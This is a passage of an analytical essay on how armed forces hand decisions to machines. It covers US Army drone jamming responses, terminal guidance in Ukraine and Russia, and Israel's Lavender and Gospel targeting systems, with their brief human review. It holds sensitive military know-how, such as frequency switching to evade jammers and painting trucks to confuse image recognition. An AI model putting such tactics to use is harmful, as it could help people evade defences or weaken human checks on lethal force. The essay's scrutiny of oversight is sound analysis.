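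The study found the pathway a workable basis for testing AI and releasing software in stages. But the rules on human oversight were spread across supplementary documents rather than included in the main steps, so each programme office had to interpret them. One office might specify how long a reviewer needs to check a target, while another might require only that a person approve it. The study examined guidance rather than real programmes, so it does not show that oversight was poor in practice. The pathway's main instruction dates from October 2020, so war is unlikely to explain why the oversight rules were missing from the main steps.

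### What drives delegation in peacetime

The expectation of attack is the strongest of the peacetime causes, and the only one that made human approval nearly impossible. A navy facing missiles that arrive in seconds has to decide in advance whether to let a machine fire, even if it never fights. The pressure on a captain to delegate still depends on how likely an attack is. Suppose an attack on a ship without automatic defences would kill 40 sailors. If the chance of an attack is one in 500 each month on a peacetime patrol, the expected loss is 0.08 lives a month. If the chance is one in five during a war, the expected loss is eight lives a month, a hundred times as many. The risk of shooting down an airliner may be much the same in peace and war, which helps to explain why a crew might leave its Phalanx on standby in peacetime.

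Data overload also created real pressure to delegate, but the Pentagon had more choice about how to respond. It could have hired more analysts or flown fewer drones. When people keep the task, some video may go unwatched, but that usually doesn't lead to the loss of a ship.

Savings on staff played some part in Patriot's automation. Its developers expected automation to reduce the need for training, and after 1991 the Army put inexperienced soldiers in important crew positions. Hawley argues that automation increased the need for expertise, because operators had to understand the software well enough to know when it was wrong. The Army saved on training every year, but the consequences became obvious only in 2003.

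Suppliers influence delegation by promoting their products and by making them available. Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, has said that a system that cuts the time from detection to strike from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete. Palantir sells such a system. Patriot shows the influence of availability, since the Army included its automatic mode partly because engineers had already written the logic for Safeguard.

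Political preference is the hardest cause to separate from the others. The Trump administration loosened the rules in Somalia in 2017, though the United States faced no new threat on the scale of a major war, and in 2026 it wanted fewer restrictions on AI suppliers. An administration that viewed the same technology and rivals differently might have kept people in more of the process.

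## Ukraine and Russia: rapid adaptation and the move to onboard guidance

American officials could choose in 2017 and in 2026 how far to loosen their own rules, but drone pilots in Ukraine have had less choice. Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, each side has jammed the radio links that control the other's drones, and a pilot who loses control a few seconds before impact will usually miss. Both armies now have drones with software that can finish an attack after the pilot loses contact.

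### Jamming and the answers to it

Ukrainian soldiers have used commercial drones since 2014, when Russia seized Crimea and fighting began in the Donbas region. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) traces what happened after 2022, partly from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers. In spring 2022, Ukrainian crews used the Mavic, a small camera drone from the Chinese company DJI, to find Russian columns 8 to 10 kilometres away. Russia responded with truck-mounted jammers, which drown out a drone's radio signals with noise. By autumn the Ukrainians had added amplifiers, remote antennas and second batteries, and could fly out to 10.5 kilometres.

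Early in 2023, crews began attacking with first-person-view (FPV) drones. Each drone carries an explosive, and the pilot uses its camera to fly it into the target. That year, jammers shrank from multi-ton trucks to devices weighing 1 to 30 kilograms, and specialists listened to enemy signals to work out which frequencies to block.

A jammer affects only the frequencies it covers, so a simple way to evade it is to change frequency. One July, according to *Fighting flight*, Russian drones in southern Donbas switched from the usual 700–1,000 megahertz to 400–500. Ukrainian jammers did not cover the new band, and Russian drones flew far behind the front and destroyed tens of vehicles a day. The Ukrainians needed weeks to understand the change and obtain jammers that worked.

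A fibre-optic drone trails a thin cable that carries the pilot's commands and the drone's video, so there is no radio signal to jam or detect. The pilot keeps a clear picture even inside a building. But the cable makes the drone heavier, slower and harder to fly. Kostiuk and colleagues write that Ukraine experimented with such drones from 2022 but struggled to make many, while Russia increased production from November 2024. Russian versions usually fly 10 to 25 kilometres, though some reports mention 65. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general who often visits Ukraine, writes for the Lowy Institute that these cables have severely limited jamming.

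An army that cannot jam a drone has to destroy it, for example by hitting it with another drone. Militarnyi's *The Battle for the “Small Sky”* describes a Ukrainian reconnaissance team that lost two aircraft in half an hour near a new Russian interceptor unit. Another crew hid its drone in the clouds to get it home, and commanders suspended flights in the area. Ukraine has since begun fitting reconnaissance drones with protection against interceptors.

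### How long a learning cycle takes

The Strategist, a website of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, estimates that in 2022 a new battlefield technology lasted about seven months in service before something replaced it. That fell to five or six months in 2023, three or four in 2024, and four to six weeks by early 2025. It is unclear which technologies these figures cover or how they were calculated. They also measure how long a technology stays useful rather than the length of a learning cycle.

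Other estimates come from people close to the war. In CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War*, Ryan reports Ukrainians telling him that a method for getting long-range drones past Russian air defences can be out of date within a week or two. Andriy Zagorodnyuk, Ukraine's defence minister in 2019 and 2020, puts innovation cycles at months, weeks or sometimes days in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026), though this is his judgement rather than a measurement.

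The dates of particular projects suggest much longer cycles. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, developers had been working on drones that recognise targets since mid-2023, because jamming kept cutting the control signal. Ukrainian forces demonstrated such drones in March 2024. Large-scale use on FPVs began only in 2025, according to the journalist David Axe (*Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, 2026). Russian developers presented the Tyuvik, a light attack drone with target homing, in June 2024 and announced serial production in May 2025.

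| What changed | Time | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Service life of a new technology | 7 months in 2022, 4–6 weeks by early 2025 | Summary in The Strategist, method unclear |
| Useful life of a method for passing Russian air defences | 1–2 weeks | Ukrainian accounts to Ryan |
| Jammers for a new frequency band | Weeks | One episode in Donbas |
| Tyuvik, from presentation to serial production | 11 months | Developers' announcements |
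| Target-recognising FPVs, from first work to large-scale use | At least 18 months | Dates from the Institute for the Study of War and Axe |

Crews can retune a radio in weeks, but a new kind of guidance takes longer because it needs cameras, computers, testing and factories. Ukraine's larger changes have not been especially fast compared with those of the British army after the Somme, which took seven to nine months to publish and first use its new platoon tactics. Ukraine's reputation for weekly innovation comes mostly from adaptations to equipment that crews already had.

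### Learning from below and from above

Ukraine's learning starts mostly with its drone crews. Zagorodnyuk describes units with their own workshops, stocks of parts and sometimes small research teams, in close contact with hundreds of firms and volunteer groups. A crew that solves a problem tells friends in other brigades or posts the answer in a messaging group, much as German divisions on the Somme passed reports to their neighbours.

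Lessons spread quickly this way, but a brigade without the right contacts may hear them late or never. Ryan says Ukraine uses dozens, if not hundreds, of drone models, while Russia uses a limited number. With so many models, instructors cannot train everyone on the same drone, and a spare part for one may not fit another. He also reports that Ukraine's general staff has become better at analysing lessons, though some people he spoke to feared that bureaucracy was damaging the improvisation of 2022.

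Russia relies more on central direction than Ukraine does. In Ryan's account, it records successful tactics along the whole front and distributes them systematically. Its Rubicon drone units have standard procedures and concentrate on finding Ukrainian drone crews. Ryan writes in SCSP's *Adaptation War* that Russian forces quickly copy methods they didn't invent. Kostiuk and colleagues write that Russia was slower than Ukraine to experiment with fibre-optic drones, although Ryan credits Russia with using them first. Either way, Russia was the first to produce them on a large scale.

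Whether improvisation or standardisation works better depends on how soon the enemy finds a counter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an army that improvises gets a remedy to 30% of its units after two weeks and no further, while an army that standardises gets it to 90% after eight weeks. If the enemy has a counter by week eight, the standardising army gets no use from the remedy. If the counter comes at week 11, both armies have had equal use of it, and if it comes at week 20, the standardising army has had twice as much. Standardisation therefore suits a cable that stays useful for years, while improvisation suits a radio frequency that works for a month.

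Assessments of which side is ahead have changed over time. After his visit in October 2025, Ryan concluded that Russia had moved marginally ahead in tactical adaptation. A year earlier, he had judged Ukraine the leader. He also thought Russia had a slight lead in front-line drones. His evidence came largely from Ukrainian commanders, who see the Russian methods that work against them but may not see those that fail. An academic article, *Russia’s Changes in the Conduct of War Based on Lessons from Ukraine*, also finds that Russia adapted successfully in drones and electronic warfare.

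Ukraine soon had successes of its own. Late in 2025, Russian vehicles were advancing under cover of fog. CEPA, a Washington think tank, says that Ukrainian units rapidly adopted equipment that removed this advantage, and Russian gains fell from about 27 square miles a day at the start of December to four by the end of the year. Heavy Russian losses may also have contributed. By April 2026 Zagorodnyuk thought each side was ahead in some areas, and in July Axe described new Ukrainian attacks on Russian supply roads as potentially decisive. Russia probably led narrowly in tactics in late 2025, but none of these assessments shows that either side has a lasting overall lead.

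An earlier report by CNAS, an American think tank, noted that neither Ukraine nor Russia had gained a decisive edge from drones, because many drone technologies are commercial and therefore spread easily. Each side's habit of copying the other also helps to explain this.

### Zhuiko's challenge to Rosen

Rosen thought that a major innovation takes about a generation and comes more easily in peace. Colonel Mykyta Zhuiko, a Ukrainian officer, disputes this in *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (Small Wars Journal, August 2026). His example is the Unmanned Systems Forces, which Ukraine created in February 2024 as a separate branch of its armed forces. He argues that this change in doctrine, organisation and force structure meets Rosen's criteria, yet took only about two years of full-scale war.

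Zhuiko concludes that Rosen's limits on how quickly armed forces can change no longer apply. In Zhuiko's view, they described industrial-age forces, which developed weapons in central laboratories and tested them for years. Ukrainian units could buy a drone, try it in combat and share the result almost immediately. One commander, Robert Brovdi, built up a drone unit that attracted money and became the model for the national force. Senior leaders mainly combined and standardised what such units had worked out, and the threat to Ukraine's survival weakened bureaucratic resistance.

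It is early to call an innovation complete when a branch is created. The US Navy set up its Bureau of Aeronautics in 1921, but Rosen dated the end of the carrier innovation to 1943. The evidence is also mixed on whether any main combat arm has lost traditional missions, as Rosen's definition requires. Zagorodnyuk says drone units make up 20% of Ukraine's personnel and inflict over 80% of enemy casualties, which would mean that artillery has lost much of its old role. But Ryan found that nearly every Ukrainian brigade had one or two drone battalions and still kept three to five infantry battalions. He also warns that many of the figures on drones come from drone units, which are always competing for resources.

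The two-year count also leaves out earlier work, including the commercial drones of 2014. Volunteers and military technologists also began work that year on what became Delta, software that puts drone video, satellite images and soldiers' reports on one shared map. Counted from 2014, the new branch took ten years. This supports Rosen less than it might seem to, because Ukraine spent most of that time fighting a smaller war in the Donbas and was not at peace.

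Civilian industry is better evidence for Rosen's argument. Before the war, DJI had developed a cheap, stable camera drone that almost anyone could fly. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes guidance systems for FPVs, previously sold cameras for watching pets. Ukraine could move quickly partly because companies had spent years of peacetime developing technology for civilian customers.

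Yet Ukraine had not been prepared in peacetime to make drones on this scale. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, seven Ukrainian companies were making about 5,000 drones a year in 2022, and by 2025 more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million FPV drones a year. Zhuiko has a strong case that a country at war can create a new branch and a new industry faster than Rosen's theory would suggest. He has not shown that an army could do so without a civilian market for similar machines. It is also too early to know whether the new branch's officers will reach the highest ranks, or whether the branch will last longer than the US Army's pentomic divisions did.

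### Why jamming favours software

A drone's radio link is weakest near the target, when the pilot needs it most. Suppose a pilot flies a drone at a truck 10 kilometres away, and the truck carries a jammer as powerful as the pilot's transmitter. Over open ground, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of distance. Halfway to the truck, the drone receives both signals equally strongly. At 500 metres from the truck, it is 9.5 kilometres from the pilot, so the jammer's signal is about 360 times (19²) stronger. The drone also descends as it attacks, and trees or a hill may then block the pilot's signal.

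An FPV drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds. A truck moving at 36 kilometres an hour travels 180 metres in that time, so a drone that continues in a straight line will miss. The drone has to be steered until it hits, and only an onboard computer is certain to keep control of the motors, because a remote pilot's radio link can fail.

This creates pressure to delegate, because a force that leaves the final approach to its pilots loses drones and misses targets. But the cause is lost communication, which the third premise does not mention. Pilots can think fast enough, but they lose their link to the drone. Fibre-optic control is good evidence for this. A cable would not help if pilots were missing because they reacted too slowly, yet it restores their ability to hit targets and keeps a person in charge until impact. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a Ukrainian AI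 executive, told Euromaidan Press that fibre optics had proved far more effective than the AI approach on which Ukrainian industry had concentrated.

Jamming therefore created pressure to find a remedy, and delegation to machines was only one option. Cables were another, but they add weight and limit range, so an army that wants a light drone or a much longer range still has reason to use onboard software.

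Ukraine's shortage of people adds a separate pressure to delegate. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* puts Russia's advantage in manpower at about three to one. DroneXL (2026) reports that SkyFall, a Ukrainian manufacturer, is testing interceptors that could launch automatically when radar detects an attack. One pilot could then oversee several interceptions at once. Human reaction time also matters more for interceptors, because the target may turn and even a small delay in the video link can cause a miss. The third premise fits better here, since people limit both the speed and the number of interceptions.

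In NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), Azhnyuk argued more broadly that Ukraine would lose if Russia used AI to make decisions and Ukraine refused, because machines can decide in microseconds while human control takes minutes, hours or sometimes days. A commander's approval may take hours or days, but an FPV pilot can select a visible truck in seconds. Russia had also not been seen using AI in the way he warned about. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, from spring 2026, the Russia analyst Kateryna Stepanenko said that automatic decision-making was still missing on the battlefield. Azhnyuk sells autonomous drones, so his forecast calls for caution, though he could still be right.

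### Terminal guidance step by step

NPR watched a test of The Fourth Law's Lupynis-10-TFL-1, an FPV drone with terminal guidance, in a field outside Kyiv. The pilot first flew it by hand, using a control stick and a video monitor. He then selected a target, an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. A red flash on the monitor showed that the drone had locked on. He let go of the stick, and the drone flew itself to the car. The software is designed to take over for the last 500 metres.

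Onboard guidance adds a camera and a small computer to the drone's ordinary flight controls. The computer finds the target in each new image and corrects the drone's course until impact. The radar dish of 1944 and the Mark 24 torpedo used the same kind of feedback.

Simple versions follow a patch of the image that contrasts with its surroundings. They need no training, but may lose a car that drives into a shadow. More advanced versions are trained on combat footage to recognize vehicles, so they can find the car again after it passes under trees. According to the Kyiv Independent, The Fourth Law's module costs roughly $70.

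The operator still chooses where to look, which object to attack and whether to commit the drone. On the LITAVR interceptor, which can lock on from up to 2 kilometres, the operator confirms the target by eye and presses a button marked "Intercept". The operator can still control the thrust and detonate the drone remotely, according to *LITAVR drone interceptors get terminal guidance system*. But if jamming cuts the link to an ordinary FPV after lock-on, nobody can call off the attack.

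Choosing the target is also what the software does worst. Kate Bondar, a researcher at the think tank CSIS, told the Kyiv Independent that it could distinguish a tank from a person, but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. One reason is that most of Ukraine's footage comes from cheap analogue cameras. If the pilot selects the wrong person, the guidance will steer the drone towards that person just as accurately.

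Terminal guidance predates the war in Ukraine. In the 1990s the US Army fielded the Javelin, an anti-tank missile that locks on before launch and then steers itself, and ordinary cameras have kept moving subjects in focus for years. These earlier uses weaken the claim that this kind of delegation happens only in war. The fighting in Ukraine created pressure to put terminal guidance on very large numbers of cheap drones.

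### How common and how reliable it is

In November 2024 only a small proportion of Ukraine's drones had AI guidance, according to The Christian Science Monitor. About a year later the Kyiv Independent described AI guidance as fairly standard on first-person-view (FPV) drones, mostly in simple forms. By October 2026 dozens of Ukrainian units were using the Lupynis drone.

Official figures suggest wide adoption, but they don't measure how many drones have guidance or how often pilots use it. *Ukraine expands use of AI for counter-UAS and aerial threat detection* (Unmanned Airspace) reports that Ukraine's defence ministry counts more than 70 systems in use with AI or computer vision, and over 200 companies making AI-enabled drones. The ministry's count doesn't show how many units of each system exist, which could be ten or 100,000. Azhnyuk expects Ukraine to make over 7 million FPVs in 2026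 (Kakissis, 2026, in *Both Russia and Ukraine are using AI-powered drones on the battlefield*), but that forecast doesn't show how many will have guidance either. Bondar suspects that marketing drives much of the talk about AI in drones.

Claims about accuracy need similar care. Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that one brigade's hit rate had risen from 20% to 80% with his company's products, but called the results preliminary. According to Euromaidan Press's summary of a Forbes article, a National Guard drone unit commander who used the name Michael found his tests of AI guidance inconclusive because the target had to stand out clearly from the background. He said a skilled pilot with good equipment could also reach 80%. Bohdan, a pilot in the 110th Mechanised Brigade, called the targeting system he had tested "raw" and said it handled moving vehicles badly. Tests like these go out of date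 quickly, and software that adds little for an expert may greatly help a beginner or any pilot whose link to the drone has failed.

Wide adoption of the module is plausible even if the 80% figure is far too high, because a small improvement in the hit rate would cover its price. Suppose an FPV drone costs $500 and hits 20% of the time, so that each hit takes five drones on average and costs $2,500. With a $70 module the drone costs $570, and each hit is cheaper if the rate rises to just 23%. At 80%, a hit would cost about $710.

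Finding a target is harder than following one that a pilot has already selected. An officer in the Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots had spotted, although developers had trained the software on plenty of footage of Russian tanks. Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, said his model identified Russian targets with over 80% certainty. That number is the software's score for how well an image matches a category. It does not measure what share of targets the software finds, because a camouflaged tank that it never notices receives no score.

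### Drones that search for their own targets

The difference between following a target and finding one matters most for "middle-strike" drones, which attack supply routes well behind the front. According to Axe, these drones began using AI targeting on a large scale in spring 2026. One of them, the American-made Hornet, has a range of more than 200 kilometres and can detect, track and attack targets autonomously. A defence source told Janes, a defence publisher, that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months (Rozouvan, 2026, in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). This figure counts drones actually used, but it comes from a single source and doesn't show how often they selected targets by themselves. Ukraine used far more FPVs, at least 200,000 a month in 2025.

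An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* said an operator could guide a weapon to the target area and leave it to search if contact failed. He expected people to stay involved because an error on a 200-kilometre flight could endanger friendly troops or civilians. A representative of Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology agency, told Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty's Georgian service (2026) that a person always authorises drone strikes and remains in full control. Both accounts could be accurate if the person sometimes authorises an attack on military traffic along a certain road and the drone chooses which truck to hit. That would delegate much more to the drone than steering towards a vehicle the pilot has already chosen, because civilians use some of these roads too.

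Russia has started to exploit the software's weaknesses. In June 2026, photographs showed Russian military trucks painted with bold zebra stripes, apparently to confuse Ukrainian image recognition. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, told Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty that a person could easily recognize a painted truck, but that developers would have to retrain the software on thousands of pictures of striped vehicles. Russian crews could then repaint the trucks, and one truck had already appeared with black and white waves instead of stripes.

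## How tempo shortens human review: the Gaza targeting systems

Painting stripes on a truck can fool a drone's software only if no person checks the target before the drone strikes. In Gaza, both the Israeli military and its critics say that an officer approved each strike. They disagree about how long those officers spent on each target and what they could learn in that time.

The average time for a check depends on two quantities. If the reviewers have *H* hours between them and must check *N* targets, each target gets on average:

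*t* = *H* / *N*

If software produces ten times as many targets and the army adds no reviewers, each target gets a tenth of the review time. The most widely quoted figures come from the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023, when an Israeli system called Lavender reportedly listed up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. An officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name he checked.

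| Time per name | Work needed for 37,000 names | Time for 100 reviewers on eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | About 2 hours |
| 5 minutes | 3,083 hours | About 4 days |
| 1 hour | 37,000 hours | About 46 days |

The table gives the work needed to check the whole list, not the work actually done, because the army did not strike everyone on it. Spending an hour on each name was also more feasible than it looks. According to RUSI's *Israel’s Targeting AI*, the military's targeting directorate consisted of hundreds of soldiers and analysts. If 300 of them had done nothing else, they could have spent an hour on every name in about 15 days.

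### What Gospel and Lavender do

Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) and Lavender are decision-support systems, like Maven. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* explains that Gospel marks buildings and other structures that may have a military use, while Lavender marks people.

Lavender gives each person a score for how likely he is to belong to Hamas or to Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The Jerusalem Post, summarising a Washington Post investigation, dates the program to 2020 and says the factors that could raise a score include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changing phones or addresses, and appearing in Hamas files. Some of these signs mean less in war than in peace, because families fleeing the fighting also change addresses often. Outsiders do not know exactly which data the system uses or how it weighs them.

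Lavender and Gospel may be more closely connected than their separate focus on people and buildings suggests. The Washington Post's sources said Lavender's estimates fed into Gospel, which analysts could query. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) describes Gospel as a tool that gathers scattered reports and links a person of interest to a place, which in Gaza would often be his family's home. Another tool, "Where's Daddy?", tracked listed people and signalled when they had gone home.

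The software may also have learned from one-sided examples. Just Security's *Unhuman Killings* cites a 2021 report by JINSA, an American think tank, on an earlier problem with the army's training data. The army had billions of pieces of intelligence about militants but had not kept records of the possible targets that analysts examined and rejected. A program trained on such data gets many examples of what militants do and few of innocent behaviour that looks similar.

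Aviv Kochavi, who headed the Israeli military from 2019 to January 2023, gave the best-known figures for the increase in target production. He said the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that in the May 2021 operation "this machine" generated 100 a day, half of which the army attacked. At 100 a day, a year would yield 36,500 targets, 730 times as many as before. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that Kochavi was comparing targets produced, not targets struck.

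He was also comparing a whole year, most of it quiet, with an 11-day operation in which intelligence staff were presumably working as hard as they could. The army had created its targeting directorate between the two. So some of the 730-fold increase came from more people working harder, and nobody outside the military can say how much came from the software.

The army worked through targets much faster after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, killing about 1,200 people. It announced that its "target factory" had completed more than 12,000 targets in 27 days, or about 444 a day. Checking each one for an hour would have taken about 56 reviewers working eight-hour shifts each day.

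### The officers' accounts and the army's reply

The figure of 20 seconds comes from Yuval Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation published on 3 April by +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, and its Hebrew sister site Local Call. The investigation relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets.

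According to these officers, the army gave sweeping approval for the use of Lavender's lists early in the war. It did not require anyone to examine the underlying intelligence or find out why the machine had chosen a name. One officer said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just long enough to confirm that the target was a man. The officers knew that about 10% of the system's choices were what the army regarded as errors, including people with only a loose connection to an armed group or none.

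If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on it. Checking a target's sex would have corrected very few of these errors. In an invented example, a list of 1,000 names contains 100 errors, ten of which are women. The check removes those ten, leaving 90 errors among 990 names, or 9.1%. The 10% figure is uncertain because it comes from an internal assessment that the sources described and no outsider has audited. It also depends on how loosely the army defined a militant.

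The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) replied in a June 2024 statement, *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, that neither system selects targets by itself. It called Lavender a database for organising and cross-referencing intelligence, and said that being listed in it did not by itself make a person a lawful target. It said that analysts had to examine each of Gospel's suggestions independently, and that an authorised officer then had to approve the target. In a later reply to the Washington Post, carried by the NZ Herald, the IDF said that its tools had, "if anything", reduced harm to civilians and made a human-led process more accurate.

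Both accounts can be partly true, because the IDF described its rules and the officers described what they did. But they contradict each other on whether the army waived thorough checks of the names Lavender produced, and only the army's orders and computer logs could settle that.

Noah Sylvia, a researcher at the British defence institute RUSI, at first doubted the more dramatic claims. To produce a finished target, Gospel would have to combine many kinds of data, judge how reliable each was and estimate civilian casualties. He thought it more likely that the software found patterns and people created the targets. The military said it aimed for a "complete match" between the machine's recommendation and an analyst's, but Sylvia noticed that it did not say what happened when they disagreed. If several people really cross-checked each recommendation, the army would lose some of the time the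 software had saved.

After the Lavender report, Sylvia wrote a second article, *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by RUSI. He still called the facts contentious, since the IDF had given no outsider access to its systems, but he thought the large number of strikes made it more believable that people were not thoroughly analysing each target. Sylvia (2025) concluded more firmly that the IDF was using AI to expand and speed up its targeting rather than refine it.

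More testimony appeared in 2026. *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (Balmer, 2026) reports on *NAZA*, a documentary named after the army's term for expected civilian casualties. Intelligence officers in the film said the system drew on thousands of hacked phones, and that the words "daddy's home", picked up by a child's phone, could be enough to trigger a strike. The film draws on 24 insiders, but Abraham co-directed it, so it is not fully independent of the 2024 investigation. Israel National News' *NAZA's allegation of a system* objects that the witnesses saw only parts of a large organisation, and that anonymous accusations against a whole army need independent verification. In October 2026 a different reporter, Yaniv Kubovich of the newspaper Haaretz, published testimony from former intelligence staff that agrees with the earlier accounts on several points.

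In a footnote to a 2026 paper on military judgement, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin dispute the account of the 20-second check. They write that the early reports of decisions in seconds were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender instead reflected how much confidence commanders required before a strike. They cite the Washington Post investigation but do not explain which part of it refutes the officers. Even if they are right, review could still be weak, because a reviewer has little to establish when the commander accepts a low level of confidence.

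### Why a check becomes brief

Reviewers may hurry because too many targets are waiting, because they trust the machine, or because their orders require only a brief check. These causes can occur together, but they need different remedies. More staff would help with a queue, and showing reviewers the machine's mistakes would help if they trusted it too much, but neither would do much if the orders allowed the strike anyway.

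Tal Mimran, a law lecturer who used to work on targeting for the Israeli government, blames volume, telling NPR that as targeting speeds up, reviewers can exercise less and less judgement. But volume alone does not easily explain the best-known case. TRT World's *Israel's AI system 'Lavender' decides who lives and dies in Gaza* quotes the officer who spent 20 seconds on each target as saying that he did "dozens of them every day". Sixty such checks would take 20 minutes. Over an eight-hour shift, he could have spent eight minutes on each, though he probably had other duties.

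Pressure to produce more targets can shorten a check even when there is enough time. A source in the targeting directorate told +972 and Local Call in 2023 that the directorate worked like a factory and that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. Like the American body count in Vietnam, this measure rewarded the wrong thing, because an analyst who spent an afternoon removing an innocent man from the list would lower his own score.

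Abraham's sources also gave some evidence of trust in the machine, saying that the army treated Lavender's output "as if it were a human decision". One of them, who had lost people on 7 October, said that the machine "did it coldly" and that this made the work easier. That officer may have valued Lavender less for its accuracy than for sparing him the choice.

Permissive orders explain most of what the officers described. If the army had told them that they could adopt the list without looking at the intelligence behind it, an officer who distrusted Lavender could still have approved a name in 20 seconds without breaking any rule. David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, told The National (2024) that if things were going wrong, it was because people had set the wrong rules, not because machines were malfunctioning. He also warned against crediting large data sets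 with "almost supernatural powers". But commanders who had heard that Lavender was right nine times in ten may have waived the checks because they trusted it.

### Automation bias among cadets

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. A reviewer with this bias may follow wrong advice from the machine, or miss a danger because the machine gave no warning. The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when it is good.

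In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin tested whether future officers are more prone to these faults than other people. In May 2025 they surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had taken the same test in 2022.

The participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds they classified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and part of the picture hidden. In most rounds they then received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and decided at random whether the advice was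 right. Participants could then keep their first answer or change it.

The main comparison used the easier rounds with AI advice, in which a careful person could see the right answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the machine's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and the public did so in 9.0%. When only the rounds in which the AI was wrong are counted, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the researchers called the adviser thoroughly tested and in 4.6% when they did not.

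Kahn and colleagues think that military education, including teaching about AI, may explain the difference, but they do not claim to have proved it. The cadets were already better at the task: they got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than chance. The model adjusts for this, but practice scores may not capture the whole difference in skill or effort. The three years between the surveys also matter, because chatbots became common in that time.

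The paper also reports algorithm aversion of about 45% in both groups, which would mean that people rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. That figure is probably too high. The number of rounds in the calculation suggests that it included every easy round with AI advice. If so, a cadet who chose the right answer and then received the same answer from the AI would count as having rejected good advice, because he did not change his answer.

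The experiment is more informative about the review procedure the IDF describes than about the one its own officers described. Cadets looked at the aircraft and gave their own answer before they heard the machine's, just as Israeli analysts are supposed to examine a target independently. The officers in Abraham's report started with a name the machine had already chosen and often saw none of the evidence for it, so they had less reason to disagree with the machine than if they had first formed their own opinion.

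Real reviewers also see wrong advice less often. The AI in the experiment was wrong about half the time, while Lavender was reportedly wrong about one time in ten. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate, so users may be more likely to miss a mistake by a system that is usually right. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the whole survey. No commander was demanding more targets, none of their friends had been killed the week before, and nobody would die if they were wrong.

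Trained people who could see the evidence and had a moment to form their own view mostly did not defer to the computer. This result weakens one simple explanation of thin review, that soldiers do so naturally. Kahn and colleagues add that if senior people write procedures instructing staff to trust an algorithm more than it deserves, the fault is theirs and not an individual operator's bias. By the officers' account, this is roughly what happened with Lavender.

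### Whether the enemy forced the pace

An enemy forces the tempo when waiting to check a target would let the enemy do serious harm or escape. A ship's crew facing a missile has seconds to respond, and a rocket launcher may drive away within minutes. Commanders choose the tempo themselves when a target would still be there the next day but they prefer to strike more targets sooner.

The rules on civilian deaths in the first weeks of the war help to tell these apart. The orders are not public, but Abraham's sources said that the army allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for one low-ranking militant, and more than 100 for a senior commander. Other militaries had set such limits before, including the American military in Iraq and Afghanistan, but Sylvia writes that the Israeli figures were far higher than Western militaries tolerate.

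A higher limit on predicted civilian deaths per strike creates more targets even if the enemy does nothing new. Suppose an army knows where 1,000 low-ranking fighters sleep. With a limit of five civilians it may bomb 200 of the homes, and with a limit of 20 it may bomb 700. If its reviewers had an hour for each target under the lower limit, they have about 17 minutes under the higher one. The higher limit also leaves less to review. Sylvia suspects that legal advice on many strikes may have only checked whether the predicted deaths were within the limit, without weighing them against the value of that particular target.

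The army's method of attacking junior militants also suggests that it was not short of time. The officers said it preferred to bomb them at home at night, and it used a system to detect when they arrived. An analyst could have checked the name during the wait. Three sources also said that the army killed junior militants only with cheap unguided bombs. It left them alone if they lived in high-rise buildings, where it would have needed a more expensive bomb. If the army was willing to let a militant live for that reason, it probably did not need to kill him within the hour.

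In the strike on the Jabalia refugee camp on 31 October 2023, the enemy did create some urgency, yet the target received more senior review than the junior men who could have waited. Common Dreams' *IDF Vets*, which summarises the Haaretz testimony in English, reports that the target was Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander in a tunnel under several large occupied buildings. The intelligence staff could not tell which building he was under. One of them recalled hearing that Biari was killing soldiers at that moment and that they had to strike. The decision went up to the chief of staff because the army expected about 100 people to be killed or wounded. A former intelligence officer said they later realised that about 250 had died.

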